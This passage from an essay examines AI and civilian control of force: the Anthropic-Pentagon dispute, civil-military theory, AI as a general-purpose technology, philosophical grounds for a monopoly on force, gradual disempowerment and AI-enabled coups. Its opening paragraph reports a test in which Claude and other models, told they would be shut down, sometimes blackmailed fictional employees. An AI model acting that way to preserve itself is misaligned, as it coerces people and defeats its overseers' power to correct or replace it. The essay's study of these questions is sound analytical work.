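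Sanctions are a bigger problem. Kohn lists disgrace, dismissal, fines and prison among the things that deter officers from defying civilians, and none of these has an obvious equivalent for software. The Department can withdraw a model or restrict its access, and the company can retrain it. These steps may fix a fault afterwards, but Feaver's theory depends on an agent that behaves better because it expects punishment. In an essay that Noahpinion quotes, Amodei described a laboratory experiment in which Claude, told it would be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Leading models from other developers often did the same. The test was artificial, but in it the prospect of a sanction made the agent's behaviour worse.

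Control over an AI model therefore has to depend more on the agent's own ethic, which Huntington emphasized. Even for human agents, some scholars think Feaver says too little about this ethic. *Principled Agents* (2017) builds on his theory by adding the culture of each armed service. An army teaches its officers an ethic of subordination over long careers, while an AI model gets whatever ethic it has from the company that trains it.

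This gives the model something like a second principal. In Feaver's terms, the Department's demand for full access to Claude is a demand to be its only principal. An "any lawful use" clause would not achieve that by itself, because the company's training would still affect how the model interprets orders and when it refuses them. To have complete control, the Department would have to train the model itself or inspect the training closely enough to know what the company had trained into it.

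### Civilian control includes Congress and the courts

Blanche mentioned only the commander-in-chief and the Department, which is too narrow by Kohn's standard. Kohn wrote that the military's subordination "must be broad, to the entire governmental structure", and he listed control by one person or branch among the threats to democracy, because it can turn the military into a tool of tyranny. Legislatures force public debate about defence and investigate mistakes, and courts hold individuals responsible for breaking the law. Kohn admitted that dividing control also carries a danger, since officers can learn to play one civilian authority off against another.

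American practice divides civilian control among the branches of government. Mackubin Owens, a scholar quoted by Blankshain, writes that the president and the secretary of defense control the use of force, while Congress directly controls the military's size, equipment and organization. An AI model is presumably equipment when the Department buys it and part of the use of force when a commander relies on it, so both Congress and the executive branch have a claim to control it. A judge who reviews a supply-chain-risk designation also takes part in civilian control.

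A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" of its AI in autonomous weapons may be deferring mostly to the Department rather than to Congress. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* found that, to its authors' knowledge, only the Department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, specifically regulates these weapons. They said they were not experts, though they had consulted one in national security law. If they are right, what counts as lawful depends largely on the Department's current policy, which it can change without a vote in Congress.

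That weakens the claim that the people's representatives have already settled the matter, but it does not give Anthropic the authority to settle it. Congress could regulate autonomous weapons but has mostly left them to the executive. Elected officials are entitled to make that choice, even if it is unwise. Thompson prefers new laws and stronger oversight, which fit Kohn's doctrine better than Blanche's formula or a limit that a company negotiates in private.

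### Whether a model should refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers do not owe complete obedience. Under US military law they may presume that an order is lawful, but they must refuse one that is manifestly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Officers swear an oath to the Constitution, and the National Defense University's reader points out that this oath does not mention obeying orders. It says the system has clear guidance for illegal orders, which it distinguishes from orders an officer considers merely unwise.

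The case for training models to refuse such orders rests partly on Kohn's own account. He thought the knowledge "that citizen forces might not heed the orders" had effectively deterred revolt. A general planning a coup needs thousands of people to cooperate, but would need fewer if software that obeys every order replaced many of them. Amodei made a related point in February when he wrote that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops.

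However, there are good reasons to be cautious about letting models refuse unlawful orders. A model may know only what someone has typed into it, whereas a soldier usually has some idea of where he is and whom he is shooting at. A clever user could therefore disguise an unlawful order as a lawful one, or an enemy could trick the model into refusing a lawful one. A fault in a model could also appear in every unit that uses it, while one soldier's mistaken refusal affects only his own unit. A court-martial cannot later decide whether the model was right and punish it if it was wrong. Luckey's objection also applies, because the company that trains the model would decide what counts as manifestly unlawful.

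Officials could largely meet Luckey's objection by writing the standard themselves, in a statute or military regulations, and having the company train its model to follow it. An "any lawful use" term allows this, because lawful use doesn't require a model to commit obvious crimes.

The comparison with soldiers does not fully justify Anthropic's two limits. The rule about manifestly unlawful orders is meant for flagrant cases. Amodei objects to surveillance on the grounds that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are unreliable. Soldiers could not rely on the rule to refuse a legal order that they thought should be illegal, or to refuse an order because their equipment was not good enough. A model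 that followed the same rule would therefore probably do some of the things Anthropic wanted to prevent.

### Declining to sell, and Ball's reply

Companies can turn down government work without being considered insubordinate, but scholars disagree about whether a senior officer may even resign over a lawful order that violates his sense of professional duty. Feaver (2015), introducing a journal issue on civil-military relations, called this a "thorny issue". Amodei accepted that it was the Department's "prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision", and he offered to keep Claude available during a move to another provider.

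Congress can narrow this freedom, as it did with the Defense Production Act. Dependence also complicates it, because it is harder for an army to plan for a supplier that withdraws during a war than for one that never sold it anything. Ball reports that officials feared Anthropic might withdraw Claude during a military operation, or that its limits on Claude's use might affect the Department indirectly, through other contractors whose products run on Claude.

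Ball agrees with much of what Luckey says. In Hyperdimensional, he writes that "it does not sound right" for private corporations to limit the military's use of technology. Contracts routinely contain technical limits, such as a warranty that lapses if a pilot flies a jet above a certain altitude. Ball thinks Anthropic's terms were more like a rule that forbids the pilot to fly that high. He thinks the military probably should not accept policy limits of this kind, and companies probably should not propose them. He argues that someone who wants a new policy on surveillance should get Congress to pass a law, although he thinks Congress now does this so rarely that people look for other routes.

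Ball's distinction applies differently to Anthropic's two limits. He compares the limit on autonomous weapons to the jet's warranty, because it depends on a judgement that current models are not good enough. The surveillance limit would remain however good the models became, so it is fully a policy limit. He also thinks no statute could define the line between technical and policy limits for every case, and no existing law forbids policy limits in military contracts. Two administrations had agreed to these limits. He calls the contract "not illegal, just perhaps unwise".

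Ball argues that the rational response to an unwise contract was to cancel it and state publicly that such limits were unacceptable. The Department could then have advised its contractors not to accept these limits from their own suppliers, or added a clause to its procurement rules barring such limits in classified AI work. Anthropic would have lost that business if it held out. Ball objects to the designation because it punished the company for refusing the government's terms. He compares this to the military demanding everyone's Google searches and threatening to blacklist Google if it refused.

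Cancelling the contract would give Luckey nearly everything his argument supports. Elected officials would decide how the military fights, and no company executive's conditions would bind them. Ball adds that democratic control is not the same as government control. He applauds the AI companies for caring about the two limits but doubts that a defence contract is the right place for them.

His remedy does depend on having another supplier. In February the Department could turn to OpenAI. If Anthropic had been the only company able to do the work, officials could not have carried out the policy they chose after cancelling.

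## The view that AI is too general to count as an instrument of force

Ben Thompson compares frontier AI to a nuclear bomb, and Palmer Luckey treats a model as military equipment once the Pentagon has bought it. Other writers think AI is much more like electricity, which every modern army depends on but nobody considers a weapon.

People who hold this view argue that the monopoly on force covers organized violence and the tools made for it. A language model mostly produces code, text and analysis, for insurers and schoolchildren as well as generals. Armies find it useful, but they also need steel, computers and canned food. If military usefulness made something an instrument of force, a principle about armies and militias would give the state a claim to most of the economy.

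Most of the people who compare AI to electricity were writing about military power, arms control or regulation, and few had Weber's account of the state monopoly on legitimate force in mind. Their work supports the premise that AI is general, but whether that generality puts AI outside the monopoly is a separate question.

### The three marks of a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard criteria for a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995). Such a technology is pervasive, meaning that many other sectors use it as an input, and it has inherent room for technical improvement. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that its progress makes research more productive in the sectors that use it. Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor.

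Pervasiveness has two parts, range of use and variety of uses, which *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) illustrates with the screw. Screws have a wide range because nearly every industry uses them, but little variety because they only fasten things together. AI plainly has variety. The same family of models that writes software for companies also reportedly helped the US military begin its operations in Iran, less than 24 hours after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk (Lawfare, 2026).

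It is harder to say how deeply AI has spread through the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that economic growth had so far been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures measure AI's effects rather than how many firms use it, but a technology that had already reorganized most industries would presumably have changed them more.

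The evidence for improvement is much stronger. Lamberth and Scharre report in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the computing power used to train frontier models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. Meanwhile, the computing power researchers needed to reach a given standard on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021.

Complementarities take the longest to appear. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new way of distributing power through the plant. Industry began using the dynamo in the 1870s, but electricity had its full effect on manufacturing productivity only in the 1920s. The economic figures for AI fit the early years of a general-purpose technology, but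 they would look much the same if AI never became one. AI clearly has one of the three marks, has much of another, and has yet to show the third on a large scale.

Ding and Dafoe point out that every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies, such as aircraft engines, have only a few uses. In a common reply to Thompson, the technology writer M.G. Siegler objects that a nuclear weapon exists to destroy, whereas AI has positive uses too. But nuclear fission also has a positive use, generating power. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists dual use among the things AI and nuclear weapons have in common, and generality among the things only AI has. The case for treating AI differently from fission therefore has to rest on the breadth of AI's uses rather than on the fact that some are peaceful.

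### What electricity did for armies

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied electricity's effect on military power. They expected electricity to change military power through many applications rather than a single major weapon, and to raise the output of the factories that supplied the army. They expected these changes to take decades.

People at the time expected electricity to be used in weapons. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would consume everything across hundreds of miles. As late as the 1930s, the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into rumours of a German "death ray". He thought it unlikely and was working on radio detection instead.

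In practice, electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telegraphs, radio and a way to aim and fire a battleship's guns from one central position. Even well-informed people missed much of this. Bradley Fiske, an officer who did a great deal to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". By the First World War, ships could hardly operate without it. Electricity also multiplied production. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the war began, and by the end its factories were building 30,000 a year.

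Russia's experience is the most relevant to state control. Before 1914 the Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans could listen in on detailed Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt them. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which require a fairly small group of specialists rather than the whole industry that electrification needs. Ding and Dafoe infer from this that general backwardness was not the main problem.

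If AI is similar, a government that absorbed its AI companies into the military could damage the civilian industry that makes AI useful to soldiers. This is a good practical argument against a state monopoly on AI, but it doesn't show that AI is not an instrument of force. The argument also rests on a single historical case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge.

Ding and Dafoe's timetable is less secure. They suggest that if AI follows the pattern of electricity, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. Lawfare objects that AI is not spreading through the military as it does through private business, and cites Claude's reported use in Iran. One campaign does not refute Ding and Dafoe, because they consider a transformation complete only when a technology has spread across many military tasks. They say Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, and still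 fell behind. But a state may care a good deal about a technology's early uses, even if the most important ones come decades later.

Predictions of death rays failed, but experts also failed to foresee radar, so people today should be cautious about predicting either that AI will produce a decisive weapon or that it never will. A general technology can still be militarily important, since electrified factories helped to decide two world wars. That advantage went to countries with strong industries, though, and no electrical company became a rival to its own government.

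### "Normal" technology and extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the comparison with electricity its best-known slogan in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue against planning for AI as though it were a humanlike being about to escape control, and warn that drastic measures based on that fear would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They instead recommend resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

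Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson (not Ben Thompson of Stratechery), who accepted their economic argument but thought AI's cyber and biological risks justify extraordinary government action. They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic as a worrying example of government control over AI products.

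They also reject the nuclear comparison on practical grounds. Like Ben Thompson, they note that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the fissile material a bomb needs. They add that the main techniques are well known and that a rival state can match the best models within months. In Weber's terms, a government could claim a monopoly on AI but would not succeed in keeping it.

Lamberth and Scharre are less pessimistic about bottlenecks. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and a few countries control the supply of the equipment that makes them. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so controlling chips is much less effective once someone has leaked or published the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan think chip controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and that governments should use those months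 to build resilience.

Kapoor and Narayanan's most important concession is that attackers can adopt AI faster than businesses, which have to build products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. They therefore rest their case about misuse on a separate claim, that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do if society invests in defence. They point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became a core part of defence. During the transition, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

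Whether this claim about attack and defence is true does not depend on whether AI is like electricity. So two of the most prominent people who call AI a normal technology do not rely on its generality when they discuss its use as a weapon.

### Patel's comparison with industrialization

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, answered Ben Thompson in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He argues that a nuclear bomb is a self-contained weapon that does one thing, while AI is more like industrialization, which transformed every part of the economy. By Thompson's reasoning, he argues, governments during the Industrial Revolution would have been entitled to requisition any factory they wanted and destroy any business that refused to comply. Patel says free societies did not handle industrialization that way.

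The history is slightly less favourable to Patel. Ding and Dafoe mention that during the First World War, the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres to keep war factories supplied. During the Second World War, the British state financed "shadow factories" to build aircraft. Neither government needed to classify electricity as a weapon to do this. Patel could fairly answer that these were wartime measures, and that they fell far short of destroying a company over its contract terms. But they show that a state can direct a technology in an emergency on other grounds, even when that technology falls outside the monopoly on force.

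Patel anticipates the objection that AI will make superweapons possible, such as superhuman hackers and fully autonomous robot armies. He replies that a seventeenth-century European could have said the same about industrialization, which eventually led to chemical weapons, aerial bombing and the nuclear bomb. Societies responded by banning or regulating those particular things, without giving the state control of all industry. He wants the law to treat AI the same way, by prohibiting destructive uses such as cyberattacks.

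Regulation of nuclear bombs, however, barred private companies from owning them at all. Patel's own precedent therefore allows complete state control of a dangerous product, as long as the government can distinguish the product from the industry that made it. He and Noah Smith disagree mainly about whether the government can do that with AI.

Patel's other reply to Thompson is that several companies build frontier models, so the government could have signed a contract with one of Anthropic's competitors. He agrees that if only one entity could build robot armies and might use its lead to take over the world, it would be unacceptable for that entity to be a private company. He says his real disagreement with people like Thompson is that he expects many companies to stay competitive.

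That is a large concession, because the company in his example might also sell bookkeeping software around the world, and its models would be just as general as before, yet Patel would still not let it remain private. His answer in that case depends on how concentrated the power is.

### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and say that banning all military AI would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Yet they also warn that large general models contain, by default, capabilities that could help someone launch a cyber, chemical or biological attack. The company doesn't have to build a separate weapon, because the training that makes a model useful to chemists may also make it useful to someone planning a poisoning. An AI model can therefore be much closer to a weapon than a steel mill is, since a factory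 still has to turn the mill's steel into tanks.

How close a model comes to being a weapon depends on the kind of attack. In the comments at Noahpinion, one reader argued that AI is not a weapon because its output cannot kill anyone. A model might explain how to make a virus, but somebody would still need a laboratory to make it. The reader added that if Amodei tried to become a dictator, the military could cut the power to his data centres. The reply was that an agent that can crash cars or blow up a gas plant on command is a weapon. The reader has a point about biology. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and they want governments to intervene at those stages, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A cyberattack has fewer such stages, because the weapon is software and writing software is one of the things models do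 best.

Another commenter pointed out that the hobby of flying remote-controlled planes led to the drones that now destroy oil refineries and radar installations. Smith called this a great point and added it to his essay. The example shows that a technology that looks harmless may not stay harmless, but it doesn't make every model aeroplane an instrument of force. A drone carrying explosives is one because its function is to destroy, and a government can control armed drones without taking over the hobby. The example therefore supports Patel's approach at least as well as Smith's.

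A more serious weakness in the comparison is that a developer trains its model to behave in some ways and not others, and an electricity company has no such control over current. The company can cut off a customer, but it cannot supply current that powers everything except searchlights or that aims a searchlight's beam. Ding and Dafoe themselves name autonomy as a feature that sets some AI systems apart from electricity.

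Patel expects AIs to make up 99 percent of the military, government and private workforce within 20 years, including soldiers, and he says that AI companies control the preferences and character of that future workforce. If he is right, a company could shape how an army fights without owning any weapons. The generality of its models would add to the concern, because the same company would also have trained the police and the civil service.

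A company's control over a model depends partly on where the model runs. A commenter at Noahpinion pointed out that a company can change the standing instructions of a model on its own servers without telling the customer. If the customer runs its own copy, the company would have to put the change into a new version and hope that nobody tested it. An army that held and tested its own copies would be much less exposed to such changes, though the copies would still start with whatever character the company had given the model.

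Patel wants models to have a robust sense of right and wrong, and he cites the East German border guards who refused to fire on people leaving in 1989. On who should decide what a model refuses, he likes Amodei's suggestion that each company publish a constitution for its models, so that outsiders can compare them and press for improvements. He thinks it would be very dangerous for the government to dictate these values, because officials could label a model manipulative for criticizing their tariffs. This argument is strong for the models ordinary citizens use but weaker for a model that controls armed drones, since the state already sets rules of conduct for human soldiers.

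### No special control, or control of particular uses

People can use the claim that AI is general to argue that it needs no special control, or that governments should control particular uses of it. Only the second conclusion follows from the claim.

When a technology has thousands of uses and few involve force, a rule covering all of them will mostly restrict people who are doing nothing dangerous. That is a good reason to aim the rule at the dangerous uses, but not to leave those uses unregulated. States banned chemical weapons even though chemistry is about as general as a field can be. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* includes this example in its list of general technologies and the treaties on their dangerous uses.

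Opposing all special control of AI requires a further premise, such as that AI adds little to existing dangers or that ordinary law can handle them. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to defending such a premise, but they also want governments to fund better defences, and they support transparency and audit requirements. A review in Jotwell adds that their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Patel wants laws against destructive uses of AI and limits on government use of it, especially for surveillance. Lamberth and Scharre think states could prohibit some military applications.

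Controlling how AI is used is difficult. Lamberth and Scharre recall that before the First World War states outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without technically breaking the rule. Such rules are also hard to enforce on software, because a state could change a weapon's program as soon as the inspectors had left. A rule about how someone uses a model may also come too late if the result is an epidemic. A government might therefore sometimes have to regulate the model itself, for instance by requiring safeguards before its release. The model's generality doesn't rule this out, but it means the restriction would also affect harmless users, so the government needs better evidence that narrower measures would fail.

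Applied to the Pentagon dispute, this approach would count a weapon that Claude controls as an instrument of force, but not a copy of Claude that drafts purchase orders. The state's claim would cover the weapon but not the ownership of Anthropic. That helps Anthropic against Thompson, who thinks the state will subordinate the whole firm. It helps much less against Luckey, because one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow was fully autonomous weapons, and the state's authority is strongest where a model is used to kill.

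## The view that a monopoly on force binds the state as well as the firm

Even people who compare AI to electricity usually accept that the state should control a model that flies an armed drone. Weber's definition only describes states, so it cannot explain why a state, rather than a church, a clan or a company, should have the right to authorise force. Political philosophers have offered reasons, several of which also restrict what the state may do. Someone who takes those restrictions seriously will think an army of obedient machines is dangerous under a president for much the same reasons as under a chief executive.

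The reasons are easier to compare using an invented company, Lantern, whose AI system could take over the army's drones, shut down its communications and defeat it within a week. Lantern's founder is honest and kind. The company pays its taxes, obeys the courts, and has never threatened anyone or hinted that it might.

### Hobbes and private war

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes justified the state's monopoly on force as a means to peace. He argued that people who live without a common power to keep them in awe end up at war, even if most of them would rather be left alone. A peaceable man cannot be sure his neighbour won't attack, so it is prudent for him to strike first, and his neighbour reasons the same way. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a review of two books, notes that life in this condition is so miserable that people will accept even an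 absolutist government to escape it.

Lantern's good behaviour would not have satisfied Hobbes. By "war" he meant any time when people are ready to fight and have no assurance of peace, even if no fighting is under way. Rival companies would want a system like Lantern's in case the founder's successor was worse than the founder. Generals would be tempted to bomb Lantern's data centres while they still could. Hobbes also thought it unlawful for a private man to keep more servants than his estate and business required, since the commonwealth already protected him, and he compared a great number of corporations within a state to worms in a man's entrails.

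Hobbes gave a conqueror the same rights as a sovereign the people had chosen, and he held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. If Lantern defeated the army and then kept order, Hobbes would tell everyone to obey Lantern. His argument supports the claim that a country cannot have two supreme powers, which is close to what Ben Thompson argues, but gives no reason to prefer the elected one.

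### Kant and the kind master

Immanuel Kant thought people would need a state however good they were. In *Force and Freedom* (2009), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein reads Kant as valuing independence, meaning that each person alone decides what purposes to pursue with her own body and property. A slave with a generous master may get everything he asks for, but only while the master chooses to give it. For the same reason, no private person, however benevolent, can bind others by his own decision. A binding rule has to come from what Kantians call an omnilateral will, a public authority that acts in everyone's name.

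Volokh explains that this adds to Hobbes because submitting to a strong warlord might end the fighting but would still leave everyone living under one man's will. Without a public authority, people's rights are only "provisional", because no one is bound by a neighbour's view of where the boundary between their land lies.

Lantern has not laid down any rules, and being strong is not in itself a wrong. A heavyweight boxer could beat up everyone on his street, but his neighbours do not depend on his goodwill, because the police would stop him. Nobody could stop Lantern, so a customer who won a lawsuit against it would collect her damages only because the founder chose to pay. Her right would have become something like a gift from him, even if he were kind. The remedy is to make court judgments enforceable against the company again, which may or may not require taking it over.

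A Kantian, unlike Hobbes, could not accept Lantern as the new sovereign. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, whose *The Privatized State* (2020) Volokh reviews, argues that voters could not adopt a constitution that made a benevolent dictator their ruler, because people must take an active part in shaping the rules that restrict them. She also rejects choosing rulers by lottery, which would treat everyone equally but leave them without representatives.

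### Removing the people who direct force

Kohn and Feaver's defence of civilian control relies on voters being able to remove politicians. The same idea can justify the monopoly itself, since people subject to force should be able to remove whoever directs it. Part of the appeal is practical, because rulers who may lose their jobs have a motive to behave. Other democrats care about the procedure itself. In *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel describe theories in which a decision has authority because citizens were entitled to take part in it as equals, whether or not the decision was good.

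On the practical version, Lantern's well-meaning founder does no immediate harm, but the worry is what happens when he changes his mind, dies or sells the company. Lantern's shareholders might be able to dismiss him, but their votes depend on how many shares they own, and most citizens own none. On the procedural version, the harm may already have begun, because legislators debating a tax on Lantern know what it could do, and some will let that influence their votes even though nobody has threatened them.

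The people whom a country bombs usually cannot vote in its elections, so a family in Iran has no more power to remove the American president than to remove Lantern's founder. If force were legitimate only when everyone subject to it could remove the people in charge, most wars would be illegitimate, including some defensive ones. Supporters of democracy normally require accountability only to a state's own population, so the principle is little help in judging how either a government or a firm may treat foreigners.

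### Acts that only officials can perform

Dorfman and Harel argue in *The Case Against Privatization* (a 2012 working paper, published as an article in 2013) that force should stay public because a private person can act in line with a state's orders but cannot execute them. On their view, if a mercenary kills an enemy soldier, the killing is his own act and not the state's. The violence was justified because the political community was fighting for its own good, and the mercenary's act does not achieve that.

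Dorfman and Harel later describe this as the difference between acting "for us" and acting "in our name". Many institutions, including private ones, do things for us, but only public officials act in our name, and citizens share responsibility for their decisions. As Volokh explains the theory, officials have this status because they belong to a "community of practice" that works out together what the public interest requires, and because politicians can step in to guide it. A contractor has some discretion, which he holds as a right against the state, while an official may have just as much but only under a mandate that the state can withdraw.

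Proponents of this view admit that history does not support it. The East India Company governed territory, privateers captured enemy merchant ships well into the nineteenth century, and private persons collected most taxes. The proponents' case rests entirely on the value of public action.

This theory gives little reason to object to Lantern while its system sits idle, because owning a weapon is not an act of war. If Lantern defeats an invader on its own initiative, everyone is safe, but on Dorfman and Harel's view the country has not defended itself. A contract with the army would not necessarily change this, since a contractor's acts remain his own. Yet they exempt wars whose aims do not depend on any particular state, such as stopping a massacre abroad, which they think anyone may fight. On their view, then, Lantern may wage a humanitarian war overseas but may not repel an invasion at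 home, although most people would fear the overseas war more.

Cordelli reaches a similar conclusion by examining the motives of private organizations. Her example is WorkOpts, a firm that states hired to run welfare services. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10 percent of them in jobs, while its parent company required an 8 percent profit. Caseworkers ended up with far less time for each person. WorkOpts formally complied with its contracts, but Cordelli argues that it did not act in the government's name, because it made its decisions partly for profit, a reason no official may act on.

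Cordelli's most useful point for military AI is that a government that stops doing a job gradually loses the skill to do it, and then cannot supervise the people who do. Its experts leave for the private sector, and it has to hire contractors to supervise other contractors. She thinks any single contract may be harmless, but that beyond some threshold a democracy has given away its ability to govern itself, which it has no right to do. A defence department that has never trained a model could easily reach that point, since it would need the company's help to understand what it had bought.

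Volokh is not convinced by any of these objections to privatization in principle. If contractors escape the rules that bind officials, the government can write those rules into the contract. Dorfman and Harel accept independent agencies, which politicians cannot direct from day to day, but a government can often get rid of a contractor more easily than it can overrule such an agency. It can let the contract expire, or break it and pay damages, but it must amend a statute to overrule the agency. Volokh also doubts that officials can act in the name of millions of people who disagree with each other. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *debating privatization*, complains of "industrial strength" Kantian arguments and thinks reasonable people will find some privatizations good and others bad.

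Volokh's replies work well for prisons and welfare offices, but they assume that the government can dismiss a contractor and enforce the dismissal. A prison company whose contract has ended has to hand over the prison because the state could send the police, whereas Lantern could ignore the termination letter.

### Nozick's protection agency and Huemer's vigilante

Some philosophers deny that the state has any special claim to force. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined people without a state who hire agencies to protect their rights. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the agencies fight or agree on a judge, and eventually one agency, or a federation of them, dominates each area. This dominant protective agency may stop outsiders from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. It then owes the outsiders compensation, which it can provide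 by protecting them too. The result closely resembles a minimal state, and Nozick argued that it could arise without violating anyone's rights.

So there is a respectable argument that a private firm could rightfully end up with a monopoly on force. Lantern has not met the argument's conditions, because its strength comes from its software rather than from people hiring it for protection, and it has taken on no duty to protect those it could overpower. But if Lantern did sign up willing clients and compensate everyone else, a follower of Nozick would need some reason other than age to prefer the army's monopoly.

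Michael Huemer's more radical *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) describes a man who locks the local vandals in his basement and then demands payment from his neighbours. Most people would call this kidnapping and extortion, although governments do much the same. Huemer examines the usual explanations of why governments may do what the man may not, including consent and democracy, and concludes that they all fail. In his view, a state may use force only where a private person could rightly do so, for example to make the passengers in a sinking lifeboat bail out water.

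Ordinary law gives him a little support. Volokh points out that anyone may use force in self-defence or make a citizen's arrest, that shops may detain suspected thieves, and that private police mostly just exercise rights everyone has. (Weber would answer that they have these rights because the state permits them.)

On Huemer's account, Lantern's founder does nothing wrong merely by owning the system, and officials who seize it need the same justification that a private citizen would. They may well have one. If a man keeps a live bomb in a terraced house, he endangers his neighbours whether or not he means to set it off, and they can fairly make him get rid of it. Huemer's denial of state authority therefore doesn't protect every private arsenal, but governments must meet the same standard for their own weapons.

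### One company, several remedies

The disagreements are clearest in proposals for dealing with Lantern. If a general seized its system, answered to nobody, and kept the peace, Hobbes would be satisfied, but Kantians and democrats would say that the country had exchanged one private master for another, probably a worse one.

Suppose Lantern keeps its system, but Congress gains a reliable way to switch it off and the company may use it only on the orders of elected officials. Kantians and democrats could accept that arrangement if it worked. Dorfman and Harel could not accept it for war unless Lantern's staff effectively became officials. Huemer would ask what gave Congress the right to switch the system off.

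Noah Smith and Palmer Luckey can both appeal to a state monopoly on force, but they need different arguments for it. Hobbes's argument is almost enough to support Smith's fear of a company that could defeat the army. It doesn't support Luckey at all when he asks who elected the executives. He needs a democratic principle, which also applies to any president who could make himself impossible to remove.

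### The same reasons applied to the state

Most of the arguments other than Hobbes's count against a sovereign whose soldiers could never mutiny as much as they count against Lantern. Hobbes would have welcomed such a sovereign. A president whose machines obey him rather than the law is imposing a private will on everyone else, even if he won an election. Voters cannot remove him if the machines will keep him in office. Kant denied that subjects may rebel against a bad ruler, so this argument is about how a state should organise its force and does not justify resisting the state.

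Another argument for this view rests on publicness. In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Dorfman and Harel argue that decisions made by AI cannot count as decisions in the public's name. Decisions in the public's name have to be transparent, and citizens must be able to take part in them and challenge them, which they think AI algorithms prevent for structural reasons. If that is right, a government that hands its decisions about force to software it owns gives up their public character, much as it would by handing them to a contractor.

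### The people whom force has depended on

These arguments concern what a state ought to be like, but states have also been restrained in practice because they needed people to do the fighting. In 1741 David Hume observed that the governed are always stronger than their governors, who have only opinion to support them. He thought an emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle but still had to win over his own guards.

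Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this restraint without anyone planning it. They think states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because states have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even totalitarian governments need people to staff the security services. States that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

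On this view, soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. The government cannot treat them, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organizations. Automation weakens both restraints, as well as the public's last resort, revolt, since AI surveillance could let a government predict unrest and stop it before it grew.

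This outcome can come about without any ruler wanting it, because a country that keeps human soldiers may fall behind one that does not, software costs less than civil servants, and officials like subordinates who don't argue or take bribes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what those laws meant. The government might seem to work better, with less crime and petty corruption, so voters would have little reason to object while their objections could still have much effect.

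In December 2024, according to Palladium, a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi using dozens of ground vehicles and drones, with no soldiers on the battlefield. Soldiers still piloted the machines remotely, however, and any of them could have refused to continue. The magazine argues that as machines take over the fighting, political power moves from the people towards the firms that make the machines. On that account, governments would still need cooperation, but from a few suppliers instead of a large part of the population.

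### How a small group could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, is about deliberate seizures of power by heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies. It describes three ways a coup would be made easier by AI that surpasses top human experts at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design, a level far beyond the systems of 2025.

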